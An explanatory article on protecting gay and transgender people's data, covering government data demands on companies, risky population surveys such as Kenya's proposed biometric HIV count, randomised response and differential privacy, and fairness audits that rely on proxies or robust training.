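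Neither exemption is unusual. The GDPR also excludes police investigations, which fall under a separate EU directive that allows police to process special category data only where strictly necessary. Every state needs some such rule, since otherwise a suspect could refuse an investigation on privacy grounds. The exemption is dangerous in Senegal and Uganda because both countries criminalise same-sex acts, and a better-drafted data protection law would not change that.

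### When such a state asks a company for data

A company with its servers and staff abroad can often refuse a government's demand for data. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to hand over data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. American law generally bars companies from giving message content directly to foreign police, except those of a few governments with special agreements. Requests made through official channels often fail if the conduct is not a crime in the country that receives them. Consensual gay sex, for example, is not a crime in the United States.

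These protections have gaps. American law lets companies give foreign police other records, such as a user's name, email address and login times, which are the dangerous ones for users of a gay dating app. A request may also name an offence other than homosexuality. Turkish prosecutors charge obscenity and prostitution, and a company that checks only whether an offence exists in its own country might comply. Large companies such as Google and Meta say they review requests against international human rights standards. Their transparency reports count requests by country but generally not by offence, so outsiders can't tell how many targeted gay people or how many of those succeeded.

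Refusing a government's demand for data is harder for a company with local staff. In 2004 Yahoo's Chinese operation gave the authorities account information that helped them convict the journalist Shi Tao, who was sentenced to ten years in prison for sending a government order to a foreign website. Yahoo argued that its employees in China had to obey Chinese law. In 2019 Russia put Tinder on a register of services that must store users' messages and give them to the security services on request. Tinder registered but said it had handed over nothing, and its owner left the Russian market in 2023. Leaving a country protects future users but takes away a way for people to meet, and data already stored there may remain.

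Dating apps and other companies at risk can decide how to protect user data before authorities request it. They can keep servers and staff with access to the data out of countries that prosecute their users, delete messages and location records quickly, and refuse any request that could expose a user's sexual orientation, whatever offence it names. They also need to monitor their own employees. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter manager of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors accused a colleague of looking up thousands of accounts for the kingdom. Strictly limiting which employees can open accounts, and logging each time they do, would make such access harder to gain and easier to detect.

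## Surveys that count people who have reason to hide

A dating app can limit what a hostile police force learns about its users by keeping little data. Health ministries and statistics offices find this harder, because they want to know how many gay, bisexual and transgender people live in a country and how they fare. They need totals rather than names, but to get those totals they usually have to ask individuals a risky question.

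The argument for asking people about persecuted identities has three steps. First, nobody can show that a group is treated worse unless someone has recorded who belongs to it. Second, officials and donors seldom pay to correct a problem that nobody can show. Third, the benefit of correcting it outweighs the risk of asking. The first two steps are sound in most places, with some qualifications, but the third often fails where the state punishes the people it wants to count.

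### An HIV model that found no women

Researchers used the records of more than 3.75 million adults at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large American health provider, to build a model that finds patients likely to get HIV, so that doctors could offer them PrEP. The model drew on 81 kinds of information. According to Healio's *EHRs can help identify potential PrEP candidates* (2019), it flagged 2.2 percent of patients and caught 38.6 percent of 83 later infections. Tomasev and colleagues point out that it caught 32 of the 69 cases among men (46.4 percent) and none of the 14 among women.

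With only fourteen women to find, a model that could identify one in ten of the women at risk would still miss them all nearly a quarter of the time, but a model that worked as well for women as for men would almost never do so. The gap is probably because male sex and recorded sex between men were among the most useful predictors, as *Artificial intelligence in HIV research*, a 2026 review, notes.

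The researchers could see this gap because health records include sex. Without that column, 38.6 percent would have looked like a modest success for both sexes. The records don't identify gay men who never told their doctor, so the researchers couldn't check how well the model worked for them. It probably gave these men lower scores, but nobody can say how many it missed.

Other teams have since built models for women. *Development of an electronic health record-based Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) risk prediction model for women* used records of 1,458 newly diagnosed women in the south-eastern United States and reached an AUC of 89.3 percent. At one cut-off, the model identified 83 percent of cases by flagging a fifth of the women. Models for transgender people have been slower to appear. In 2020, *A Review of HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Streamlining Strategies* found questionnaires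 that predicted HIV risk for men who have sex with men and for people who inject drugs, but none for transgender people or cisgender women.

Survey categories can also fail to fit the people who answer. Tomasev and colleagues argue that sexual orientation and gender identity can change over time and between cultures, so some attempts to record them may be misconceived. HIV programmes avoid part of the problem by counting "men who have sex with men", because the virus spreads through behaviour, not identity. That category is of little use for studying discrimination at work, which depends on what an employer believes about a worker. Some HIV surveys have also misclassified transgender women as men who have sex with men, which hides them in the data.

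### Thirteen thousand men

Kenya, where sex between men is a crime, reported to UNAIDS, the UN's HIV programme, that it had 13,000 men who have sex with men. That is about one in a thousand of the country's more than ten million adult men. The figure appears in *Everyone said no* (2018), a report by the Kenyan health rights organisation KELIN and a coalition of groups representing people at high risk of HIV. Kenya gave no figure for transgender people or prisoners.

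Planners use such numbers to decide how many clinics, tests and condoms a group needs. People KELIN interviewed said the lack of accurate estimates made it hard to persuade donors to pay for services. HIV was three times as common among these men as in the general population, so a low count meant too little money for a group that especially needed it.

Kavanagh, Baral and colleagues (2018), in *Biometrics and public health surveillance in criminalised and key populations*, describe a "data paradox" in which data are scarcest where programmes most need to grow, and countries that criminalise a group tend to report implausibly few members or none. They cite a study based on Facebook and other social media that produced counts many times larger than other estimates.

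A government that wants to jail gay men may not spend more on treating them, even if a survey finds more of them. But international donors pay for much of the HIV work in Kenya, so a count can bring in money there even if the government is hostile. The people who answer the questions take the risk but seldom benefit directly, so Kavanagh and colleagues hold surveys to a stricter standard than technology used to treat patients.

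Online surveys let researchers collect data in countries that criminalise homosexuality without sending anyone to a respondent's door. The HIV information site Be in the KNOW describes a study based on a 2019 online survey of 3,191 gay and bisexual men in 44 African countries. The study linked punitive laws to lower rates of HIV testing. Such surveys miss men who are offline or afraid to open them, and there may be more of these men in the countries with the harshest laws.

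### Questions removed from American surveys

On 20 January 2025, US President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to recognise only two unchangeable sexes. Under the order, agency forms that ask for a person's sex must offer "male" or "female" and may not ask about gender identity. Agencies then began removing questions about gender identity from their surveys.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics removed questions about gender identity from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a large sample of households about crime, including crimes nobody reported to the police. The survey had included them since 2016. Researchers used the 2017 and 2018 answers to estimate that transgender people suffered violent crime about four times as often as other people. Without those questions, researchers can't use the survey to find out whether that gap has grown or shrunk.

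Health agencies also took down web pages, including data from a national survey of high-school students. In February 2025 a federal judge ordered them to restore pages. This brought back old figures but did not require any agency to resume asking the questions.

The presidential order does not require agencies to drop questions about sexual orientation, so the loss of data affects transgender people most. States, universities and charities can still survey them, but few can afford samples as large as the federal ones. If 1 percent of adults are transgender, a survey of 1,000 people will include about ten of them, far too few to estimate a crime rate.

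Removing a gender identity question from a federal survey takes away evidence of harm to transgender Americans but leaves most of their exposure in place, because it does not affect passport files, medical claims or answers already collected. Some transgender Americans may still be glad that a federal interviewer no longer asks, since the same government issues passports that can out them and Congress has lifted the confidentiality of census answers before.

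Household surveys can count some gay people without asking about orientation, because they ask how the people living together are related. *How Common Are Same-Sex Unions in South Africa?*, published by allAfrica, used surveys going back to 2002 and found that 1.4 percent of men and 1.0 percent of women in cohabiting relationships were in same-sex unions. The method misses everyone who is single or lives apart from a partner. It works in South Africa because same-sex couples can marry there, but in Senegal a truthful answer would amount to admitting a crime.

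### Whom people are willing to tell

The accuracy of a count depends on people's willingness to answer. In *Taste for Privacy*, Lovato, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026) asked 782 students at the University of Vermont to rate, from 1 (very comfortable) to 7 (very uncomfortable), how they felt about sharing personally identifiable data with 17 kinds of recipient. Students were most comfortable sharing with friends, followed by medical professionals, and least comfortable sharing with strangers and companies they had no dealings with.

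Gay and lesbian students were less comfortable than heterosexual students with medical professionals (by 0.71 points) and employers (by 0.58 points). Students who chose a gender other than male or female were less comfortable with the police than men or women were, and this was the study's largest gap between any two groups.

These gaps can distort comparisons between gay and straight patients. If only the gay patients who trust their doctors say that they are gay, the patients a hospital records as gay will mostly be people who get on well with its staff. A comparison based on those records could show no disparity where a large one exists.

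The students had all agreed to wear a health-tracking ring, and the researchers paid them, so the sample excludes people who refuse to join studies. The questions also covered personal data in general rather than sexual orientation. The averages therefore probably understate how reluctant people are to tell an official that they are gay.

People may readily answer a health survey and still object strongly if their answers reach an employer. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, asked 400 students about software that infers personal data to pick job candidates or to predict who will drop out of a course. The students expected the use of demographic data to lead to stereotyping and discrimination, but they were much less inclined to call such data private in itself.

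### Counting true statements

List experiments are designed to encourage honest answers by hiding what any one person said. Researchers split respondents at random into two groups. One group reads, for example, four harmless statements, and the other reads the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have had sex with someone of my own gender". Each person reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.0, about 10 percent of people have the sensitive trait.

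Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2013), in *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Anti-Gay Sentiment*, tested the list method with 2,516 Americans. The comparison group answered direct questions privately and anonymously on a computer, which was already good practice. The list method still raised reports of a non-heterosexual identity by 65 percent and of same-sex experience by 59 percent. Towleroad's *New study finds polls may underestimate anti-gay attitudes, size of LGBT population* (2013) gives the percentages behind these increases.

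| Share of respondents, in percent | Direct question | List method |
|---|---|---|
| Non-heterosexual identity | 11 | 19 |
| Same-sex experience | 17 | 27 |
| Disapprove of an openly gay manager | 16 | 27 |

Participants were not a random sample of Americans, so these figures are not estimates for the country. The columns can still be compared, because participants were randomly assigned to a method. The count also depends heavily on the question. With either method, the number of people with same-sex experience is far higher than the number who call themselves something other than heterosexual.

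People hid prejudice as well as orientation. *Measuring the Sources of Taste-Based Discrimination Using List Experiments*, by Listo, Muñoz and Sansone, also found this in Chile, where respondents understated their discomfort with gay people by 15 to 23 points. A government that relied on direct questions would underestimate both the number of gay people and the hostility they face.

A higher figure may not be more accurate, because people may also miscount. Coffman and colleagues tested for this with eight harmless statements, and for seven of them the list method made no significant difference. But *List randomization for eliciting HIV status and sexual behaviors in rural KwaZulu-Natal* (Haber, Harling and colleagues, 2018) reports a very different result from South Africa, where the researchers interviewed 483 people and could check their answers against HIV test records they already had.

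| Estimate, in percent | List method | Direct question | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV-negative | 56 | 47 | 32 |
| Refused this year's HIV test | 55 | 13 | 15 |

The list method did worse on both questions, and its estimate of refusals was far off. The design may partly explain this. Only one group had to count, while the other answered each statement separately, so counting mistakes did not cancel out as they would in the usual design. Haber and colleagues also suspect that the task confused people, even though they could keep count on their fingers behind their backs.

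*Addressing sensitivity bias in survey questions on sexual behaviour* (Bogler, Francis and colleagues, 2026) used the list method in Tanzania, where same-sex relations can be punished with life imprisonment. Interviewers visited 2,270 adults aged 40 and over in Dar es Salaam in 2017 and 2018. The list method's estimate of same-sex experience was 5.1 percentage points higher than the estimate from direct questioning, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Among men, the gap was 22.4 points.

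The men's figure suggests a good deal of hiding, but its size is doubtful. Men made up only about a third of the sample, so the overall gap of 5.1 points implies that the list method found less same-sex experience among women than the direct question did. That makes little sense unless the lists were unreliable. More than a fifth of respondents reported that none of the statements on this list was true, compared with fewer than a tenth for every other topic. Someone for whom only the sensitive statement is true would have to answer "one", and may fear that the interviewer will guess which statement it is. Bogler and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

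### Letting chance answer

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed another method, now called randomised response. The respondent spins a pointer that the interviewer cannot see. With probability 0.7 it lands on "I am in the group", and otherwise on "I am not in the group". The respondent says only whether the statement is true. A "yes" may come from a gay man who got the first statement or a straight man who got the second.

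Let *p* be the chance of the first statement, *π* the true share of people in the group and *λ* the share who say yes. Then

*λ* = *pπ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *π*),

and solving for *π* gives Warner's estimate:

*π* = (*λ* − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1).

If 320 of 1,000 people say yes, the estimate is (0.32 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 5 percent.

A "yes" raises the chance that a particular person is gay only from 5 percent to about 11 percent. Of the 320 people who gave that answer, about 35 are gay (70 percent of 50) and 285 are not (30 percent of 950). A police officer who obtained the forms and picked out everyone who answered "yes" would misidentify about eight in nine of them.

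The price is precision. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically lands from the truth by chance, is

√(*λ*(1 − *λ*) / *n*) / (2*p* − 1),

where *n* is the number of respondents. For 1,000 people it is 3.7 percentage points, so the 5 percent estimate could easily have come out at 1 or 9. A direct question that everyone answered honestly would have a standard error of 0.7 points. To match it, the randomised survey would need about 29 times as many people.

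The method is meant to elicit honest answers, so it is fairer to compare it with a direct question that some people answer falsely. Suppose half of the gay respondents deny being gay. The direct survey will then give an estimate of about 2.5 percent instead of 5, however many people take part. With 1,000 respondents, that estimate is still usually closer to the truth than the randomised one. The randomised survey does better only above roughly 2,100 respondents.

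The method also works only if people follow the rules, which is hard when "yes" sounds like a confession. Suppose one respondent in ten, gay or straight, says "no" whatever the pointer shows. The share of yeses drops from 32 to 28.8 percent, and the formula gives an impossible estimate of minus 3 percent gay. Even a straight man has good reason to cheat, because the rules sometimes require him to say "yes" to a stranger in a country where that could get him arrested.

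### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a general measure of the kind of protection Warner's method gives. A procedure satisfies it at level ε (epsilon) if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.718. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

In Warner's survey, someone in the group says "yes" with probability 0.7 and someone outside it with probability 0.3. The ratio of these probabilities is 7/3, and ε, its natural logarithm, is about 0.85. Seeing the answer can raise an observer's odds that a person is in the group by a factor of at most 7/3, whatever else the observer knows. Making the pointer less random improves the estimate but weakens the protection.

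| Chance of "I am in the group" | ε | Chance of membership after a "yes" | Standard error with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 7% | 7.8 points |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 11% | 3.7 points |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 17% | 2.2 points |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 32% | 1.4 points |

The protection also weakens with repetition, because the ε values add up. If the same person takes part in five yearly rounds, spins afresh each time and says "yes" every time, the odds that he is gay are multiplied by 7/3 five times, which raises the probability from 5 percent to about 78 percent. A survey that returns to the same people should therefore avoid linking a person's answers across rounds or let each person reuse the first randomised answer.

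A statistics office can publish much more accurate figures for the same ε if people trust it with their true answers. The office adds a small random number to the total before publishing it. For a count of people at ε = 0.85, this typically changes the total by one or two people, which hardly matters in a survey of 1,000. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 census.

Adding noise to the published table does not protect the file of true answers from a court order, a thief or a new government. Randomising each answer before anyone records it protects people even from the office that runs the survey. This makes the results much less precise, but it is worth doing where the office itself may become the threat, as the Census Bureau did for Japanese Americans in the Second World War.

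Neither version hides what is true of a group, so tables for small areas can remain as dangerous as those the bureau gave the army. Gajavalli and colleagues make the related point that an AI model trained with differential privacy may protect the people in its training data and still infer secrets about a job applicant who was not in that data.

### Fingerprints in Kenya

Randomising answers doesn't protect people if taking part reveals that they belong to the group. Everyone in a survey of men who have sex with men is presumed to be one, so a list of participants is dangerous even without their answers. This became the central problem in Kenya, where between 2015 and 2017 the health authorities planned a new study to replace the doubtful count of 13,000 men. They proposed to identify participants by biometrics such as fingerprints or iris scans. The Global Fund, which finances programmes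 against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, was to pay for the study.

The authorities had a reason to want fingerprints, because a person who is counted twice inflates the total. A sex worker who works at two sites may meet the survey team at both. Some methods also depend on recognising people the team has already met. For example, if a team counts 500 men in one week and 400 in a later week, and 50 appear both times, it can estimate a total of about 500 × 400 / 50 = 4,000 men.

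Community groups said they learned of the biometrics only after Kenya's ethics board had approved the study. Their greatest fear was that police would use health data to find people to arrest. GALCK, a Kenyan gay and lesbian coalition, warned in *Fighting to Protect Human Rights* that officers could match the fingerprints against police records. Some people KELIN interviewed doubted that even a good privacy policy would help, because new leaders could override it or a court could order the health agency to share the data. Kenya had no general data protection law until 2019.

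Technical safeguards solve only part of this problem. Kavanagh and colleagues explain that better scanners store only a code that nobody can turn back into a picture of the finger. But the same finger always produces a match, so anyone who has the database and access to the person can look up the record. Patients also can't change their fingerprints as they could a phone number or nickname.

The groups stayed united, won support from international agencies including UNAIDS, and got the biometrics removed before the study began. The researchers also agreed to involve community researchers. The dispute returned a year later. Nzioka's *Why key populations in Kenya are opposed to biometrics* (November 2018) reports that the government was again proposing fingerprints for the count. Mwakilishi's *Trump Hands Kenyan Gays, Sex Workers a Major Reprieve* reports that PEPFAR, the American government's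 HIV programme, refused to pay unless the ministry left out the fingerprints.

Mwakilishi also reports that the ministry defended biometrics as a way to stop people collecting free HIV drugs to sell. Unlike counting, this would require the ministry to recognise individual patients long after the survey, so it strengthened the groups' suspicion that data collected for one purpose would be used for another.

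KELIN's account describes its own campaign, and the government's HIV programme did not respond to its requests for an interview. It records fears rather than cases of misuse because the groups stopped the plan before anyone gave a fingerprint. Even on accuracy, though, the officials had the weaker argument. The official count was probably too low by a large factor, while double counting would have made the new one too high by much less. Fingerprinting would have prevented double counting but frightened away people the official count had missed. Wall and colleagues (2015) found some evidence of that reluctance in Zambia, where sex workers did not readily accept a fingerprint-linked system during recruitment.

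Survey teams can also spot repeat visitors by asking participants for an anonymous code they can reproduce later, or by keeping the same staff throughout the study so that they recognise faces. Some teams note tattoos, which seems a poor idea where police may read the notes. None of these methods is perfect, but a forgotten code makes the survey only slightly less accurate and doesn't harm the respondent.

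### UN guidance, and when not to ask

The committee that interprets the UN covenant on economic and social rights says that states should improve disease surveillance and break the data down by group, but also that affected people have a right to take part in health decisions and that health data must remain confidential. Kavanagh and colleagues conclude that governments may not declare data on these groups impossible to get and, except in very rare circumstances, may not collect it in ways that violate people's rights.

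Another UN text, the Siracusa Principles, sets out when a state may limit rights such as privacy. The limit must be necessary and serve a legitimate aim, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve that aim. Collecting fingerprints in a survey that could use anonymous codes would fail the last test. In 2018, the UN human rights office advised those who collect data to do no harm, to involve the people concerned, and to let individuals decide whether to disclose their own identity.

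The World Health Organization and UNAIDS recommend that researchers counting people at risk of HIV first define the group and the area, learn how visible the group's members are, and review existing data, which can spare people a new survey. In a November 2016 note on the Kenyan plan, UNAIDS reaffirmed that the groups under study had a right to a meaningful say in the methods.

A signed form doesn't guarantee that someone consented freely. KELIN argues that people can't consent freely if they must agree in order to get HIV tests or treatment. Rohingya refugees faced the same problem with their aid cards. A survey team can avoid it by keeping the survey separate from the clinic, so that people can refuse without losing access to tests or treatment.

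KELIN wants UN guidance to require that community representatives help lead the research rather than only do its low-paid fieldwork. Representatives who help design a survey can reject a question before anyone is asked it. They can still be wrong about what others want, especially gay men who are too afraid to join any organisation.

UN agencies have said less about when to stop a survey. In October 2018 Kavanagh and colleagues noted that neither the World Health Organization nor the main funders had published a policy on biometrics in HIV surveys. They considered such methods unsuitable in many countries. KELIN proposed that donors fund no biometric or similarly intrusive survey where the law punishes the people being studied and does not protect their data.

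The same reasoning applies to surveys that don't collect fingerprints. In Senegal in late 2026, a team that invited gay men to a known address would give police a place to watch, even if it randomised the answers. Even an anonymous online survey could leave a trace on a phone that an officer later opens. Planners there could instead estimate needs from the numbers of tests and treatments that clinics already report without names. The estimate would be worse, but nobody would have to identify himself.

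## Fairness methods that do not record who is queer

A rough national total may be enough for planning clinics, but a hospital that wants to test its software for unequal treatment needs to know something about each patient. The standard method compares error rates between recorded groups. If the software ranks patients by urgency, an auditor calculates how often it ranked urgent cases too low among gay patients and among straight patients, then subtracts one rate from the other. Other tests compare how often each group gets a favourable decision (demographic parity), or how often qualified people in each group get one (equality of opportunity). All of these tests require a record of each person's group.

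The sexual orientation column is usually missing or almost empty. *Development of a natural language-processing application for LGBTQ+ status in mental health* (Heslin, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff at South London and Maudsley, a large British mental health provider, had filled it in for only 4 percent of patients. About 40,000 people were in treatment there on a given day in 2019, so at that rate about 1,600 would have an entry. If 5 percent of those were gay, an audit of everyone in treatment that day could identify about 80 gay patients.

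Tomasev and colleagues give several reasons why a characteristic goes unobserved, and each needs a different remedy. Form designers who never thought to ask about it can add a question, but adding one makes things worse where asking is illegal or puts people in danger. Even when answering is safe, no set of checkboxes fully captures an identity that can change. Hospitals also routinely remove HIV status and drug use from the health data they publish to prevent patients from being re-identified. Developers then lose useful information and cannot check whom the loss affects.

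Software can treat gay people worse even when its data doesn't record sexual orientation, because other columns may act as proxies for it or the model may fit straight people better. Some developers still consider leaving orientation out a form of fairness, on the grounds that software can't use data it doesn't have.

### Estimating the gap from a proxy

American regulators have long faced this problem with race. The law forbids lenders to discriminate but generally bars them from asking the race of applicants for credit cards or car loans. Regulators therefore estimated race from surnames and addresses, using census figures on how common a surname is in each group and where each group lives. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) reports that such estimates supported a $98 million fine against a car lender. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are now considering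 similar methods.

Surnames give almost no indication of who is gay, so an auditor would need more revealing proxies, such as likes, friends or places visited. Tomasev and colleagues warn that defining a group by proxies can also build stereotypes into the audit.

Even a fairly good proxy for sexual orientation hides most of a gap in error rates when the group is small. Suppose a service has 10,000 users, 5 percent of them gay, and its software makes mistakes about 20 percent of gay users and 10 percent of straight users. If a proxy labels 80 percent of each group correctly, and its mistakes are independent of the software's, the measured error rates will be about 11.7 percent for users labeled gay and 10.1 percent for users labeled straight, so the 10-point gap will appear as about 1.6 points.

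| | Users | Software errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Straight | 9,500 | 950 | 10% |
| Labelled gay by the proxy | 2,300 | 270 | 11.7% |
| Labelled straight by the proxy | 7,700 | 780 | 10.1% |

The true gap is 10 percentage points, but the auditor measures 1.6. As with the face classifier, most people the proxy labels gay are straight, and their lower error rate shrinks the measured gap.

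An auditor who knows how often the proxy is wrong can correct for this. Let *s*₁ be the share of gay users among those labelled gay, here 17.4 percent, and *s*₀ the share among those labelled straight, here 1.3 percent. Then

observed gap = true gap × (*s*₁ − *s*₀).

Dividing 1.6 points by 0.161 recovers the 10-point gap but also magnifies chance variation. With 10,000 users, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 4.7 points, compared with 1.8 if the auditor knew everyone's orientation, so the proxy audit would need roughly seven times as many users to be as precise. The correction also depends on the proxy's accuracy for people who hide their orientation, which the prediction experiments did not measure. If the proxy identified only 60 percent of gay users and the auditor kept the same correction, the estimate would be about 7 points instead of 10.

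### When the proxy's mistakes follow the outcome

The correction fails if the proxy's mistakes are related to the outcome. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a town that has a rich and a poor neighbourhood, each with 100 loan applicants. The rich one has 70 applicants from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. The bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70 percent of the advantaged group and 30 percent of the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns each applicant to the larger group in their neighbourhood will find a gap of 100 points.

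One remedy is to count each applicant partly in both groups, according to the probabilities. Each person in the rich neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of an advantaged applicant and 0.3 of a disadvantaged one, and the estimate is exactly 40 points. Chen and colleagues prove that this works if applicants with the same proxy values have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The method understates the gap if the bank also favours the advantaged group within each neighbourhood, so it is least reliable when the bank treats neighbours differently because of who they are, which is what most people mean by discrimination.

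Chen and colleagues tried both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded applicants' race. Assigning each person to one group overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while splitting people between groups understated them.

More recent work confirms that the direction of the error is hard to predict. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that when auditors put estimated race into a regression, each group's result becomes a mixture of several groups' true results. This pulls the estimates towards the majority even if the proxy is right about most people. But in data linking North Carolina voters' self-reported race with car insurance prices, the estimated gaps sometimes shrank and sometimes grew, because the proxy's mistakes also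 depended on each area's racial mix and wealth.

An auditor might use visits to gay bars as a proxy for sexual orientation. That would pick out people who live in cities and have money to go out, so an auditor of loans could wrongly conclude that gay people do better than straight people.

*Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tests proxy estimates on a standard income dataset by hiding the recorded race and comparing the estimates with the true values. In the comparison where the proxy was most informative, the estimated difference was 0.034, close to the true 0.028. The estimates for two other comparisons were far off. The researchers could tell which estimates had failed only because the dataset recorded race.

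A developer may also adjust a model until its results are equal across the groups defined by the proxy. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives examples in which the results for the real groups remain unequal.

### Models that read clinical notes

Doctors and nurses often write about a patient's relationships in notes and letters even if they leave the form blank. Heslin and colleagues trained a language model to find such passages because they wanted to know whether LGBTQ+ patients fare worse in specialist mental health care, which few studies have examined. In earlier studies of talking therapy, lesbian and bisexual women had poorer results than heterosexual women, but gay and bisexual men did as well as other men.

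People labelled 10,000 short extracts from the notes, and the model learned from 8,000 of them. In the other 2,000, it found 93 percent of the passages showing that the patient was LGBTQ+, and 95 percent of the passages it marked were correct. Run over the records of 496,988 people, it marked 22,369 of them, or 4.5 percent, as LGBTQ+. Heslin and colleagues then had someone check 100 random sentences, and the model had classified 84 of them correctly.

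The scores measure accuracy on single passages, but the model labels a person LGBTQ+ if it marks any passage in their record as positive, so its mistakes accumulate in long records. The test results imply that it wrongly marks slightly under 1 percent of the passages that do not show the patient to be LGBTQ+. If its mistakes were independent, a straight patient with 20 such passages would have about a one in six chance of getting the label. Common mistakes include marking a note because it mentions a patient's gay brother or says that a patient's peers called him gay. The labelling rules also counted patients as LGBTQ+ if they were unsure of their sexuality or if staff had referred them to an LGBTQ+ service.

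Long records can also distort the comparison. Among people in treatment on one day in 2019, the model marked 9.7 percent, more than twice its overall rate. Heslin and colleagues suggest that this is because many older records contain little text. But people who are ill for longer also have more notes, so they are more likely to have a passage that reveals their orientation. A comparison could then find that LGBTQ+ patients are sicker even if orientation made no difference. Chen and colleagues described this problem, in which a proxy's errors correlate with the outcome. Researchers could reduce it by comparing patients with similar amounts of text.

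The researchers used records with the names removed, and a committee chaired by a patient approved the study. They did not ask individuals for consent, but left out anyone who had opted out of research. These safeguards are reasonable for one research database in London, but a hospital, or whoever takes control of it, could run similar software on records that still have names. A few words spoken in confidence years ago, or a remark by a relative, would then be enough to put a patient on a searchable list. Tomasev and colleagues raised this objection to earlier systems of this kind, which could not guarantee that they would mark only patients who had told their clinicians.

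Software can also examine clinicians' writing rather than patients' identities. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* describes a method for detecting wording that misgenders transgender and non-binary patients, uses their former names or casts doubt on what they say. A hospital could use it to report the number of such passages per ward without keeping a list of patients, although staff would still need some way to know which pronouns were wrong.

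### Reporting a range

An auditor using proxies for a protected class can calculate the smallest and largest disparities that fit the data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) showed that proxies generally cannot determine a disparity exactly, so any single estimate depends on strong assumptions.

In the example of 10,000 users, the software made 270 errors among the 2,300 people labelled gay, of whom 400 were gay. Anywhere from none to all of those errors could have affected gay users. The software could also have made errors on anywhere from none to all of the 100 gay users whom the proxy labelled straight. Gay users' error rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 74 percent, and the gap between their rate and straight users' could range from 11 points in their favour to 67 points against them.

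A proxy that was right about 99 percent of each group would narrow the range a great deal, to between 8 points in gay users' favour and 13 points against them, but it still would not establish that they were worse off. Auditors can narrow the range further by using more detailed proxies, or by assuming that error rates change smoothly as the proxy changes. They can't check that assumption without knowing who is gay.

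*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea without labelling any individual. In its example, a bank knows its customers' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity, and a public census table shows how ethnicity and occupation are related. The researchers generate every combination of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fits the available data, calculate the gap in loan approvals for each, and report the highest, lowest and average gaps.

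In 25,000 simulated cases, the range always contained the true gap. The method more or less guarantees this when the bank's data and the census describe the same population, but in most of the simulations the two did not match exactly. The average was much less reliable. It was almost right overall, but individual estimates typically missed the true gap by about 15 points, more than many of the gaps auditors hope to find. The researchers tested only three variables with two possible values each, because the calculation grows very quickly as variables are added.

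For sexual orientation, an auditor could use the 2021 census of England and Wales, which included a question on it. The range would probably be wide, since occupation is a weak predictor of who is gay. But the bank would never have to guess a customer's orientation, so it would have no list of gay customers that could be stolen or handed over.

### Improving results for the worst-off group

Even an auditor who finds a gap may close it in an unhelpful way. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested ways of making models fairer on American census survey data. One common method, which sets a different cut-off for each group so that error rates match, reduced accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points, both for the population and for the subgroup the model served worst. Most of these models lost so much accuracy that a careful auditor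 would have rejected them, but someone who looked only at the gap might have accepted them.

Another approach is to make the model work as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. If 5 percent of users are gay, and the software makes mistakes about 20 percent of them and 10 percent of everyone else, the average error rate is 10.5 percent. Closing that gap would lower the average by only half a percentage point, so ordinary training may do little about it.

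Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, replaced the average with a worst case. The developer needs to choose only α, the size of the smallest group to protect, as a share of all users. The training then looks for the model *θ* that solves

min over *θ* of max over *Q* of the average loss under *Q*.

Here *Q* is any reweighting of the data within a distance of (1/α − 1)² from the original. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss over all such *Q* is at least as high as the average loss of any group of size α or larger. Reducing this worst-case loss therefore limits how badly the model can do for such a group, even though nobody knows who is in it.

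In practice, training ignores every prediction whose loss is below a chosen threshold η and squares the amount by which each other loss exceeds it. With a threshold of 1, losses of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 would count as 0, 0.25 and 4, so training concentrates on the worst mistakes.

The researchers tested this on software that suggests the next word to type. They trained it on 366,361 tweets, which an earlier study had sorted into African American and standard American English. Then 1,000 paid workers used it to retype tweets in one dialect or the other. For the minority dialect, the median satisfaction score rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of people willing to keep using the software rose from 70 to 85 percent. Scores for the majority dialect fell slightly. The workers were copying other people's tweets, so this is only indirect evidence about speakers of the dialect.

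Willingness to return matters because a service learns from the people who stay. In one of the researchers' simulations, a model began by serving two equal groups equally well. Small random differences then drove away a few more people from one group, so the next model fitted that group less well, and after 500 rounds hardly any of its members were left. A dating or health app that serves transgender people badly could lose them in the same way, and its overall satisfaction score might rise as they left.

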